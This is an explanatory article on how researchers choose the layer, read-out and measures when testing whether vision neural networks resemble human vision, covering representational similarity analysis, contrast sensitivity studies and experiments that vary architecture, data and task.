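# Choosing which layer and read-out to use when testing whether a neural network is human-like

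## What a test of human-likeness measures, and what the tester must choose

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The calculations depend on numerical settings called weights, which a training algorithm gradually adjusts over many examples until the network's output comes close to a target. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of the human visual system, because some networks trained on visual tasks respond to pictures in ways that partly resemble activity in the primate brain. Human-likeness, or alignment, is how closely a network's responses or internal representations match human behaviour or brain activity on the same stimuli.

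A neural network computes in stages called layers. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers, the first layer computes new numbers from the grid, and each later layer computes its own from those of the layer before, up to the output. Each number comes from one unit of the layer, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A tester can record the activations of any layer, which nobody can do with every neuron in a living brain. Human vision also has stages. Signals pass from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1), and then to areas that deal with whole objects.

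What a layer computes after training depends on the network's architecture, training environment and task. For a network that processes images from a car's camera, the architecture is the type and number of layers and the connections between units, which engineers fixed before training. The training environment is the data the network learned from, including its statistics, such as a million street scenes shot on clear days. The task, or goal, is the function the network was trained to perform, here labelling every pixel as road, car or pedestrian.

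### Human data and network tests

Human data come from behaviour or brain recordings, and *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) uses both. For the behavioural data, about 12,000 people looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out, making about 4.7 million choices across 1,854 kinds of object. For the human brain data, eight people viewed about 10,000 natural scenes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.

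How human-like a network appears can depend on which human data it is compared with. Mehta and Bonner trained networks to sort photographs into a few broad classes, and compared them with networks of the same architecture trained on the usual 1,000 classes. With as few as eight classes, the coarsely trained networks matched or exceeded the 1,000-class ones on high-level visual cortex and beat them by a wide margin on the odd-one-out judgments. In early visual cortex, neither kind of training made much difference.

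Human answers and brain scans are also noisy. The same person may answer differently on another day, so even a perfect model of vision would not reach a perfect score. The noise ceiling is the highest score that the variability of the human data allows.

There are also two ways to test the network. One is artificial psychophysics, which treats the network as a human observer. Psychophysics measures which physical differences people can detect, and the artificial version derives a decision from the network's responses, such as whether a faint pattern is visible. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, showing 45 large vision models the patterns that vision scientists show to people. They specified the patterns in physical units of light because the rounding errors in an ordinary 8-bit image are often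 larger than the smallest difference a person can detect.

Artificial physiology records the responses of single units or layers in a network, much as an electrode records from a brain. The same property can often be measured with either physiology or psychophysics. In *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) used both to measure receptive fields, the patterns to which individual units respond. For the physiological version, they presented isolated points of light and colour and recorded the units' responses. For the psychophysical version, they showed gratings on a background of one particular fineness and inferred the units' tuning from the drop in the network's overall response.

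A network doesn't respond to a test the way a human participant does, so the tester has to turn its activations into an answer. The read-out location is the layer or layers that supply the activations, and the read-out mechanism is the rule that converts them into a decision or a number. The rule can be as simple as a distance between two lists of activations or as complex as a second network trained as a classifier.

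### Representational similarity analysis

Comparing a layer directly with a brain area is difficult because nobody knows which unit corresponds to which voxel. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, usually called RSA, that avoids this problem. The tester measures how similar the stimuli are to each other within each system, then compares those similarities between the systems.

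Write aᵢ for the list of activations that stimulus i produces in the chosen layer. The distance between stimuli i and j is

d(i, j) = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where r is the Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 when the two activation patterns rise and fall together, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. Distances for all pairs fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. The tester builds a second table from the human data, with voxels or behavioural judgments in place of units, and computes

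score = ρ(network distances, human distances)

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, taken over one half of each table because the other half repeats it. Spearman's measure replaces each distance by its place in the order from smallest to largest, so it checks only whether the two systems put the pairs in the same order.

Here is an invented case, with three pictures and a layer of four units.

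| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The activations for cat and dog correlate at 0.8, those for dog and car at 0.4, and those for cat and car at 0. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives the network's distances. Suppose people rate how different the objects in each pair are on a scale from 0 to 1, with the results in the fourth column.

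| Pair | Network distance | Network rank | Human distance | Human rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat–dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dog–car | 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Cat–car | 1.0 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's formula for n pairs is 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference in rank. With n = 3, it gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The cat and the dog are the most similar pair in both rankings, but the rankings differ on which of them is further from the car.

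A score of 0.5 on three pairs is not evidence of human-likeness, since a random ordering scores 0.5 or higher half the time. Real tests therefore use hundreds or thousands of stimuli; a full table for 1,854 objects has more than 1.7 million pairs. But the three-pair example does show how much the score depends on the tester's choices. A Pearson correlation between the same two columns of distances gives 0.78 instead of 0.5. Another layer of the same network might also keep the cat and dog close together but place the dog further from the car than the cat is, in which case the score would be 1.

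The choice of distance matters too. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) points out that the correlation distance disregards the overall level of activation. If every activation for the car doubles, its correlation distances stay the same, while its Euclidean (straight-line) distances change. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox that extracts activations from networks, offers both distances and two more.

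RSA requires these choices, but the tester fits no weights to the human data, so the match cannot come from an extra trained component.

### The contrast sensitivity function

RSA suits large collections of pictures of objects. For the earliest stages of vision the standard measurement is much older and simpler. The contrast sensitivity function, or CSF, shows how sensitive a viewer is to gratings of different fineness. A grating is a pattern of stripes that alternate smoothly between light and dark or between two colours, and its fineness, or spatial frequency, is the number of light–dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. Contrast is the strength of the difference between the stripes. If C(f) is the lowest contrast at which the viewer can detect a grating of frequency f, then

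CSF(f) = 1 / C(f)

so a viewer who needs 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50.

Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured the curve by showing a small grating patch in one quadrant of a screen and asking the observer which quadrant it was in. A computer adjusted the contrast from trial to trial, and each threshold took 25 to 35 trials.

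The curve for luminance (light against dark) was band-pass, with sensitivity peaking at 1 to 2 cycles per degree and falling off for both coarser and finer stripes. The curves for red–green and yellow–violet gratings were low-pass, with sensitivity highest for the coarsest stripes and declining as they became finer. In very dim light, 0.02 candelas per square metre, the luminance curve also became low-pass.

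The human curve therefore changes with the viewing conditions and the observer. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined data from 18 studies into one model and list the influences, which include the brightness and colour of the background, the size of the patch, its distance from the centre of gaze and the observer's age. The position of the peak also varies. Vila-Tomás and colleagues count a network curve that peaks around 4 cycles per degree as strongly resembling the human one, but Wuerger and colleagues found a human peak well below that. Patch size is probably part of the reason, because the patches in their 2020 experiment shrank as the stripes became finer, and smaller patches are harder to detect.

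For a network, the tester has to choose some of these conditions. A pixel has no inherent size in degrees, so Vila-Tomás and colleagues assumed that an image of 128 by 128 pixels covers two degrees of the visual field. A different assumption would shift the whole curve along the frequency axis. They measured visibility as the distance between the network's response to a grating and its response to a flat field. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, studied networks that output an image, so they could divide the output contrast by the input contrast. That is impossible with a human observer, so the experimenter has to work from thresholds.

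### Why the layer and the read-out are hard to choose

Vila-Tomás and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, but they first made its argument in a talk at a workshop in Bristol in June 2022. They argue that training environment, task and architecture are related in a nontrivial way, which makes it difficult to choose the layers to measure from and the read-out mechanism. They conclude that the field needs new tests of human alignment that are "independent of the training data and goal".

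There is good evidence that neither a network's architecture nor its task alone determines what each layer does. A tester therefore cannot assume that the third layer, for example, stands for V1 in every network of the same design. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared two networks with the same early layers, one tuned to predict how people rate image quality and the other trained to segment images, and found very different colour responses at the same point. Li and colleagues found that networks that achieve the same goal equally well can have human or non-human contrast sensitivity functions (CSFs), depending on their architecture.

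A bad result at one layer may mean that the network is unlike a person, or that the tester read from the wrong layer. A good result is also ambiguous, because a powerful enough read-out can produce human-like behaviour by itself, even from signals as raw as the retina's.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues assembled a set of stimuli from classical vision science that covers ten properties of early human vision. Such stimuli stop a network from scoring well merely because the test resembles its training, but they don't tell the tester which layer to read. Vila-Tomás and colleagues accept this. In their procedure the user still chooses the location and the mechanism, and they claim only that the tests make the effect of those choices easy to see and help to rule models out.

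The difficulty goes back to the 1970s, when David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, two founders of computational neuroscience, proposed that scientists explain the brain at separate levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* lists four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. Later accounts usually merge these into computation, algorithm and hardware. The separation is appealing because it resembles software engineering, where an engineer can write a good program without knowing the chip in detail.

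A neural network's task belongs to the level of computation, and its architecture belongs roughly to the level of algorithm and mechanism. If these levels were separate, a researcher could explain the human CSF by its purpose alone, such as removing blur and noise from the retinal image, and any network that served that purpose well would show the same curve. Li and colleagues' finding counts against this separation.

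Poggio himself came to doubt the separation between levels. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalled that the idea grew out of work on the fly's visual system, which had stressed studying all levels at once, and that this emphasis almost disappeared from the famous version. He called for renewed attention to the links between levels and added learning and evolution to the list of levels. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, Poggio (2021) went further and denied that the framework "strictly applies to the brain".

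Vila-Tomás and colleagues present this change of mind in the context of modern tools for optimising models, but the doubt is older. Poggio was already arguing the point in a 2012 paper, where he also called deep networks "likely to be just a distraction". His reasons came from biology, so his agreement provides little direct evidence for the argument about networks. That evidence has to come from experiments that vary architecture, data and task.

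### The tester's decisions

In practice the choices come in roughly this order:

1. **Which human data to match.** Behaviour and brain recordings can give different verdicts, and so can early and high-level visual areas.
2. **Psychophysics or physiology.** The tester either derives decisions from the network's responses or examines units and layers directly.
3. **The read-out location.** Any layer is a candidate, and so is a combination of layers.
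4. **The read-out mechanism.** A distance adds almost nothing to the network, while a trained classifier adds a component of its own.
5. **The stimuli and the setting.** This includes the size of a pixel in degrees, the units of light, and how literally to copy the human experiment. To measure sensitivity to wavelength, for example, a tester can adjust the energy of different lights until the network's responses match, as in the classical human procedure, or present lights of equal energy and compare the size of the responses.
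6. **The measure of agreement.** Pearson and rank correlations can disagree about the same data, and either one needs a noise ceiling beside it before anyone can call a score high or low.

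## A small experiment that varies architecture, images and task

Finding out which factor makes a network human-like requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed, which means training many networks from scratch. Li and colleagues (*Journal of Vision*, 2022) did this for the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) by keeping the networks very small. They trained networks with about 50 combinations of architecture, images and task.

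Li and colleagues were testing an idea some 30 years old. Joseph Atick and colleagues had suggested that human sensitivity to stripes of different fineness follows from early vision's task of enhancing a degraded retinal image. They worked with linear filters, which multiply each spatial frequency by a fixed amount. Their best filters boosted some frequencies and cut the ones where noise was stronger than signal. In that explanation, the task alone determines sensitivity, whatever kind of system performs it. Li and colleagues replaced the filters with neural networks of several designs.

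### Repairing the image on the retina

An autoencoder is a network whose output has the same format as its input, so a photograph goes in and a photograph comes out. In the simplest version, the network only has to reproduce its input. This is trivial unless the architecture makes it hard, so designers usually add a bottleneck, a middle stage with fewer numbers than the image, which forces the network to compress.

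For their main task, Li and colleagues trained the network to restore images that they had degraded with blur like that of the eye's optics and noise like that of the retina.

The simplest network for this job is linear, and a stack of linear layers does nothing that a single filter could not do. Mathematicians have long known the best filter for the task, the one with the smallest average squared error. It is the Wiener filter, which multiplies the contrast at each frequency f by a gain

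G(f) = H(f)·S(f) / (H(f)²·S(f) + N(f))

where S(f) is the strength (power) of frequency f in typical images, H(f) is the fraction of contrast that survives the blur, and N(f) is the power of the noise. The invented numbers below show what the formula does to coarse, medium and fine stripes.

| | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction surviving the blur, H | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Noise, N | 10 | 10 | 10 |
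| Luminance signal, S | 10,000 | 400 | 4 |
| Gain for luminance | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Colour signal, S | 500 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Gain for colour | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.002 |

For luminance, the coarse stripes need little correction. The medium stripes have lost contrast to the blur but are still well above the noise, so the filter boosts them. The fine stripes have sunk below the noise, so the filter suppresses them. The result is a band-pass curve, which peaks in the middle like the human curve for luminance. The colour signal in this example is 20 times weaker, so it sinks below the noise at coarser stripes, and the curve falls without a peak, like the human curves for red–green and yellow–violet. One task therefore yields both shapes, which is why explaining the human curves by their purpose has been so attractive.

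### Reading sensitivity from the output

Li and colleagues fed gratings to the trained network and, because its output is an image, could compute

CSF(f) = C_out(f) / C_in(f)

where C_in(f) is the contrast of the grating at the input and C_out(f) its contrast at the output. A ratio of 0.5 means that the network halves the contrast of stripes of that fineness. The tester doesn't have to pick an inner layer or train a classifier. The price is that the method works only for networks that produce images, which rules out most of the networks that people propose as models of the brain.

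The human CSF is based on detection thresholds, but this ratio can be related to it. Suppose a viewer detects a grating once its contrast at the output reaches a fixed level c. If the network multiplies the contrast at frequency f by g(f), the faintest detectable grating has an input contrast of c/g(f), and the sensitivity is the inverse, g(f)/c. The ratio and the sensitivity therefore differ only by a constant factor, provided that the gain does not change with contrast, though in a nonlinear network it usually does, at least a little.

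Nobody knows c for a network, and human sensitivities run into the hundreds while the ratios stay near 1. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the network curves by scale factors fitted to the human curves before measuring the distance between them. This is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass. Suppose human sensitivities are 100, 200 and 100 at three frequencies, and a network halves every grating, so its curve is flat. Without scaling, the root-mean-square distance is about 141. The best single factor raises the flat curve to 133 and reduces the distance to 47. Scaling makes the score depend on the shape of the curve, but it also keeps a flat curve from scoring very badly.

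The formula also doesn't specify which gratings to use. Li and colleagues used gratings with the same kind of degradation as the training images. Clean gratings give a different CSF for the same network. One cause is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the standard nonlinear element in such networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Noise pushes some units' inputs above zero and others below it, so the gain for a grating depends on what else is in the image.

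Whether to test the network with clean or degraded gratings depends on which part of the visual system it models. In an experiment with people, the grating on the screen is clean, but the eye's optics and noisy photoreceptors degrade it before it reaches later neurons. If the network models only those later neurons, degraded gratings match the human experiment more closely, because clean ones leave out the effects of the eye.

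A related choice is where to measure the input contrast. Suppose the optics halve the contrast of a fine grating and the network has learned to double it. A grating with 10% contrast on the screen then reaches the network at 5% and leaves it at 10%. The gain is 1 measured from the screen and 2 measured from the network's input, so a clean 10% grating fed straight to the network would come out at 20%. Both gains are defensible, but experimenters express human thresholds as contrast on the screen, so only the gain measured from the screen corresponds to them.

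### More layers, better repair, less human curves

Li and colleagues first varied the depth of the network. The task error measures how far the repaired image is from the original, and the CSF distance measures how far the network's curves are from the human ones, so lower is better for both.

| Network | Task error | CSF distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 ReLU layers | 10.8 | 24.5 |
| 6 ReLU layers | 8.5 | 33.1 |

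Adding four layers cut the task error by about a fifth but increased the network's distance from human behaviour by about a third. The linear network was the worst at the task yet among the closest to humans, which purpose alone cannot explain.

A likely reason is that the shape of the human curve reflects a compromise that a more capable network can avoid. A linear filter has one gain per frequency for the whole picture, so it cannot treat the fine detail of a leaf differently from the noise in a patch of sky, and it has to suppress the finest stripes everywhere. Several ReLU layers can learn to smooth the noise in the sky while keeping the detail in the leaf. A perfect repairer would return every grating at its original contrast, so its sensitivity measured from the original would be flat. On this reading, the human curve comes from a system that repairs images under tight architectural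 restrictions.

Li and colleagues say their result need not contradict studies that find deeper networks better at modelling higher-level vision, since their own tasks were low-level. Their best network for this kind of enhancement differed from the human CSFs by 11% of the maximum sensitivity, which is a respectable fit for such a simple model.

### Changing the task and the images

With the architecture fixed at two ReLU layers, changing the task changed the CSF distance. Training on photographs with blur and noise gave a distance of 28.4. Training only to undo colour shifts, like those caused by a different lamp, gave 34.9 in one version and 42.6 in another. People also adjust to the colour of the light, so a visual system could plausibly learn this task, but learning it doesn't produce the human CSF. Blur and noise affect stripes according to their fineness, while a colour cast affects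 coarse and fine stripes alike, so training a network only to remove casts does little to make it treat them differently.

Changing the images made much less difference. Li and colleagues repeated the training on cartoons, which have flat areas and hard outlines, and got nearly the same pattern. The training environment could still matter, because cartoons may be too similar to photographs in their balance of coarse and fine frequencies, which the Wiener formula depends on. Sharp outlines produce strong coarse frequencies and progressively weaker fine ones, much as photographs do. A fairer test would use images with a substantially different balance.

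Researchers at the University of Valencia changed the environment more drastically in *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks* (2024). They trained networks to label each pixel of an image by the kind of object it belongs to. Some learned from daylight street scenes, others from underwater pictures with a strong blue cast, and others from pet photographs that the researchers had turned grey. All were variants of the U-Net, a common design for this task, and some had an extra layer modelled on the way neighbouring neurons inhibit each other.

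The researchers then simulated changes of lighting and recorded how far the colours could shift in each direction before the labelling got noticeably worse. They compared this region of tolerance with the MacAdam ellipse around white, the small region of colours that a person cannot tell from white. The ellipse is longer in a yellow–blue direction than in a red–green one. In the networks trained on daylight scenes, the region of tolerance was longest in roughly the same direction. The colour statistics of the training images influenced the result more than the differences in architecture did.

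For colour discrimination, the environment seems to matter more than the architecture, whereas Li and colleagues found that the images barely mattered for contrast sensitivity. These results are compatible because each ranking depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. Underwater pictures and grey pets differ from daylight streets much more than cartoons differ from photographs, and the Valencia team chose them to be different. Adding a layer to a U-Net, however, is a modest change in architecture. The studies also use different measures. The edge of a network's region of tolerance depends on how large a drop in performance the tester accepts, and the Valencia team calls the comparison with the MacAdam ellipse an analogy.

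### Why no factor earns the credit alone

Li and colleagues' most telling result comes from changing architecture and task together. They trained each of seven bottleneck architectures, labelled A to G, on two tasks. In pure reconstruction, the network had to reproduce a clean image despite the bottleneck. In the other task, it also had to remove blur and noise. These are the CSF distances for architectures A and G.

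| Architecture | Pure reconstruction | Removing blur and noise | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 39.2 | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| G | 34.9 | 33.0 | 1.9 |

The task makes a great difference to human-likeness in A but almost none in G, so a study of only one of them would reach a conclusion that doesn't apply to the other.

Which architecture is more human-like also depends on the task. G is 4.3 points closer to people on pure reconstruction, but A is 7.6 points closer on blur and noise. Averaging over the two tasks gives mean distances of 32.3 for A and 33.95 for G, which makes the choice of architecture look unimportant because the two differences partly cancel.

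Going from architecture A on pure reconstruction (39.2) to architecture G on blur and noise (33.0) gives a total improvement of 6.2 points. One might still hope to work out how much of that is due to the task.

- If the task changes first, the distance falls by 13.8, and the switch to G then raises it by 7.6. The task earns 13.8 points.
- If the architecture changes first, the distance falls by 4.3, and the new task then takes off another 1.9. The task earns 1.9 points.

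Both routes start and finish in the same place, and nothing in the data favours one order over the other. The task's effect is 13.8 points on one route and 1.9 on the other, whereas it would be the same on both if the two factors simply added up. Statisticians call this difference of 11.9 points an interaction, and here it is larger than the task's average effect of 7.85. The task's contribution therefore has no single value, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

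Li and colleagues conclude that goal and architecture are not independent. Vila-Tomás and colleagues cite this work as evidence against Marr and Poggio's separate levels, but Qiang Li and Jesús Malo co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent sources. A tester therefore cannot assume that a result from one network holds for another that shares only its task or only its architecture.

### How far to trust the numbers

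Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different networks. Li and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for two of their models. They trained the other 49 configurations only once each.

Networks that are nominally the same appear in more than one comparison with different scores. The network with two ReLU layers has a CSF distance of 24.5 in one comparison and 28.4 in another, and the network with four layers has distances of 28.5 and 25.5. Differences of three or four points can therefore arise without any deliberate change, and some of the findings above are smaller than that. Architecture G's improvement of 1.9 points, for example, may not be real. The effect of going from two layers to four is also uncertain, because the shallower network is more human-like in one pair of scores (24.5 and 28.5) and less human-like in the other (28.4 and 25.5).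 The rise of 8.6 points from two layers to six is harder to attribute to chance.

The interaction of 11.9 points is probably real too, but the margin is smaller than it seems because the interaction combines four training runs, each with its own randomness. If the random start explains the two discrepancies, a single score has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points and a combination of four scores has one of about 5. An interaction of 11.9 would then be around 2.4 standard deviations from zero. That is fairly good evidence, but the estimate rests on just two pairs of scores, and among seven architectures some pair would show a sizeable gap by chance. Retraining A and G 20 times each would settle the question and take little compute, because the networks are so small.

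The experiment's small scale is convenient but limits how far its results generalize. These are toy networks with a handful of layers, and a finding from comparing two layers with six may not extend to networks with a hundred. Li and colleagues restrict their claim about depth to the networks they explored.

### The same curve in networks trained for other jobs

In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) asked whether the human CSF also appears in networks that were not trained on blur and noise. They examined 240 networks that had already learned various tasks, from denoising to recognising objects. Most of these networks don't output an image, so the researchers could not use the ratio of output to input contrast as a general measure. They copied the human experiment instead.

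The researchers first froze a network's weights and extracted its activations. On these they trained a linear classifier, which decides using a weighted sum of the activations, to pick the higher-contrast image from a pair of natural images. They then gave it pairs in which only one image contained a grating, varied the grating's orientation and frequency, and determined which gratings it could detect. Psychologists call this kind of task a two-alternative forced choice, and it is a standard way to measure thresholds in people.

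The curves were broadly human-like, with an inverted U for luminance and two low-pass curves for colour, but their exact shape depended on the task. Networks trained on low-level tasks such as denoising and autoencoding fitted the human data best, which agrees with Li and colleagues. But human-like curves also appeared in networks trained to detect edges or recognise objects, so repairing the retinal image cannot be the only route to a human-like CSF. Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that efficient processing of the natural world shapes the curve, whatever the purpose of that processing.

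This evidence is stronger than the autoencoders' in one way, because it comes from full-sized networks and a different team. It is weaker in another, because Li and colleagues could change only the task, whereas a ready-made denoising network usually also differs from a ready-made classifier in its design and training images. A difference between their curves therefore has several possible causes. The trained read-out adds a further complication, because the classifier had learned about contrast from natural images, and part of the human shape may come from that training.

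The two studies don't fully agree on architecture either. The 2024 paper on colour discrimination cites both for the claim that deeper networks may do better at their goal while behaving less like people. But Akbarinia and colleagues emphasise that a human-like CSF appears in every architecture they tested, in the early layers of some networks and the intermediate or final layers of others. Their code makes it easy to test different layers. Ecosyste.ms' *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, a copy of the code's instructions, requires the user to name the layer at which to cut the network before training the classifier. Li and colleagues' autoencoders could be far from human at the output and still have a human-like curve at some inner stage, which a test of the output alone would miss.

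There is also some doubt about which human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) a network should match. People see less contrast in a brief flash than in a picture they can study, and how much less depends on how fine the stripes are. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that the human-like CSFs reported for deep networks in 2023 match the standard curve for unlimited viewing time. Many experiments that compare people with networks show people each image only briefly. In the 2026 paper, the image blur that best aligned networks with people followed the human CSF for a 200-millisecond presentation quite closely. A network can therefore have the right CSF by the textbook standard and still be more sensitive to fine detail than the participants it is compared with.

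## What large networks show about architecture, data and task

Li and colleagues could vary architecture and task together because their networks were tiny. The networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain take far more computing to train, so most researchers download networks that other laboratories have trained and score each one against human data. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), they then treat correlations between the scores and the training data, objective or architecture as hints about what constrains biological vision. Downloaded networks usually differ in all three respects, so a few teams have more recently trained families of large networks from scratch, changing one factor at a time.

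### What the ready-made networks suggested

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used 1.46 million odd-one-out judgments from 5,301 people. For each triplet of pictures, they computed how similar each pair was from the network's activations, and took the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's answer. The score is the share of triplets on which this answer matches the human one, and guessing gives 33.3%.

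The highest accuracy any model could reach is estimated at about 67.2%, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The ceiling is below 100% because people disagree about some triplets. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but answers differ for a knife, a table and a candelabra.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.099, so networks that recognise objects better are hardly any more human-like in judging similarity. The number of weights made no difference either.

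Two comparisons within the collection come closer to real experiments. Networks with the same 50-layer design (ResNet-50) but different training objectives had substantially different odd-one-out scores. Networks with different architectures but the same objective had similar scores, although some classified photographs much better than others. All these networks learned to sort the same photographs into the same 1,000 classes, so the objectives differed mostly in the formula that penalises mistakes during training.

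The training objective also mattered for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Some are trained to produce similar activations for two altered copies of a photograph and dissimilar activations for different photographs. These matched people better than networks trained only to make the copies' activations similar, even though they classified ImageNet images less accurately.

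The effect of the training data was clearest after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of each network's activations to some of the human answers. Networks trained on captioned images, and one trained on a very large private collection, then scored 60 to 61.5%, about four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images but gave similar scores, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that more data of the same kind won't close the remaining gap. EcoSet, whose makers chose images for their relevance to people in order to bring networks closer to human perception, produced less human-like networks than ImageNet did.

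Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, had already reached a similar conclusion by comparing 72 networks with fMRI responses in 16 regions of the human visual system. Whether a network used convolution, the operation that applies the same small filter at every position in an image, had very little effect on how well it predicted the brain responses. The training task had clear effects, with classification and self-supervised learning giving better predictions.

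Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about size in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. Larger networks predicted people's choices better (ρ = 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (ρ = 0.52). In one task, 91 participants decided which of two dinosaurs would want each of 120 pictures as a gift, and had to work out from feedback that one dinosaur liked, for example, metallic things. In another, 82 participants chose between pairs of pictures to collect rewards. For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a linear model on the network's activations and the correct answers up to a given trial, then used its prediction for the next trial to predict the person's choice.

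The make-up of the collection is a more likely reason for this than the read-out. A linear model can pick out the single feature that a task requires from a large network's activations, but Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted linear transformations and found no benefit from size. In the collection, CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions, took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task, and they had trained on 400 million to 2 billion images. If those networks also tend to be large, then size, data and objective will all correlate with the score, whichever of them is responsible.

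Demircan and colleagues partly separated the effects of architecture, data and task by using networks that another team had trained on one collection of 15 million captioned images. At every network size, networks trained to match images with captions predicted human behavior better than self-supervised ones, and networks trained on both objectives did best. They note that this comparison still doesn't fully separate task from data, because a caption may carry more information than an altered copy of the same picture.

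### One family of networks, three factors

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained their own networks instead of using a mixed collection. All are versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta. A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining information within small neighbourhoods. Four of the networks differ in size and trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs. Another three have 300 million weights each and trained on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The researchers also followed the largest network, with 7 billion weights, through its training.

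Raugel and colleagues compared the networks with two kinds of brain recording. The fMRI data were the same recordings of people viewing natural scenes that Mehta and Bonner used. The other kind was magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons and is much faster than fMRI but shows less precisely where the activity is. Four people had viewed 22,500 images in the scanner. The researchers computed three measures.

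The encoding score tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activations can predict the brain's response. Let X be the table of activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and Y the table of brain responses, with a column for each voxel or sensor. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ controls a penalty on large weights. The researchers fit W on some of the pictures, predict the responses to the others, and correlate prediction with measurement.

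The spatial score tests whether the order of the layers matches the layout of the brain. It is the correlation, across brain regions, between the depth of the layer that best predicts a region and that region's distance from V1. The temporal score is the correlation, across layers, between a layer's depth and the time after the picture appears at which that layer best predicts the MEG signal.

Training had the largest effect on the encoding score. The 7-billion-weight network's average score across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, with 0.45 in the best voxel. Size had a consistent but much smaller effect.

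| Network | Weights | Layers | Encoding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 21 million | 12 | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 12 | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 24 | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 32 | 0.107 |

Each step up is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but having about 50 times as many weights adds only 0.011. Training the largest network adds more than five times as much. That comparison is rough, because the largest network's final 0.09 is lower than the Small network's 0.096, so the two analyses can't have been done in quite the same way.

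Training on every kind of image made the network more brain-like, but ordinary photographs did so more than satellite or cell images on all three measures and in every region the researchers studied, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that photographs may resemble what human eyes take in, or that the pictures participants saw in the scanner may have resembled the training photographs. If the second explanation is right, the advantage comes partly from the test, which is the problem that led Vila-Tomás and colleagues to ask for tests independent of the training data.

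The temporal score was high, 0.96 in the main text and 0.84 beside the corresponding plot. The spatial score was about 0.4, but it depends on how brain regions are ordered. Raugel and colleagues' 2026 conference version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, replaced distance from V1 with a published map that runs from sensory to abstract regions. With that map, the score rose during training from −0.32 to only 0.13. The improvement was similar to the one measured with distance from V1, but the final match was much weaker.

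Raugel and colleagues conclude that network size, amount of training and image type affect brain similarity both independently and in interaction, but their design supports only part of the claim about interactions. They measured each network throughout training, so they could see how size and image type change the course of learning. However, they varied image type in networks of only one size and varied size on only one type of image. Their results therefore don't show whether size and image type interact, for example whether learning from satellite images would reduce brain similarity more in a small network than in a large one. They also found that size helps mainly in higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex and makes little difference in V1 and V2.

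### Fewer classes, same everything else

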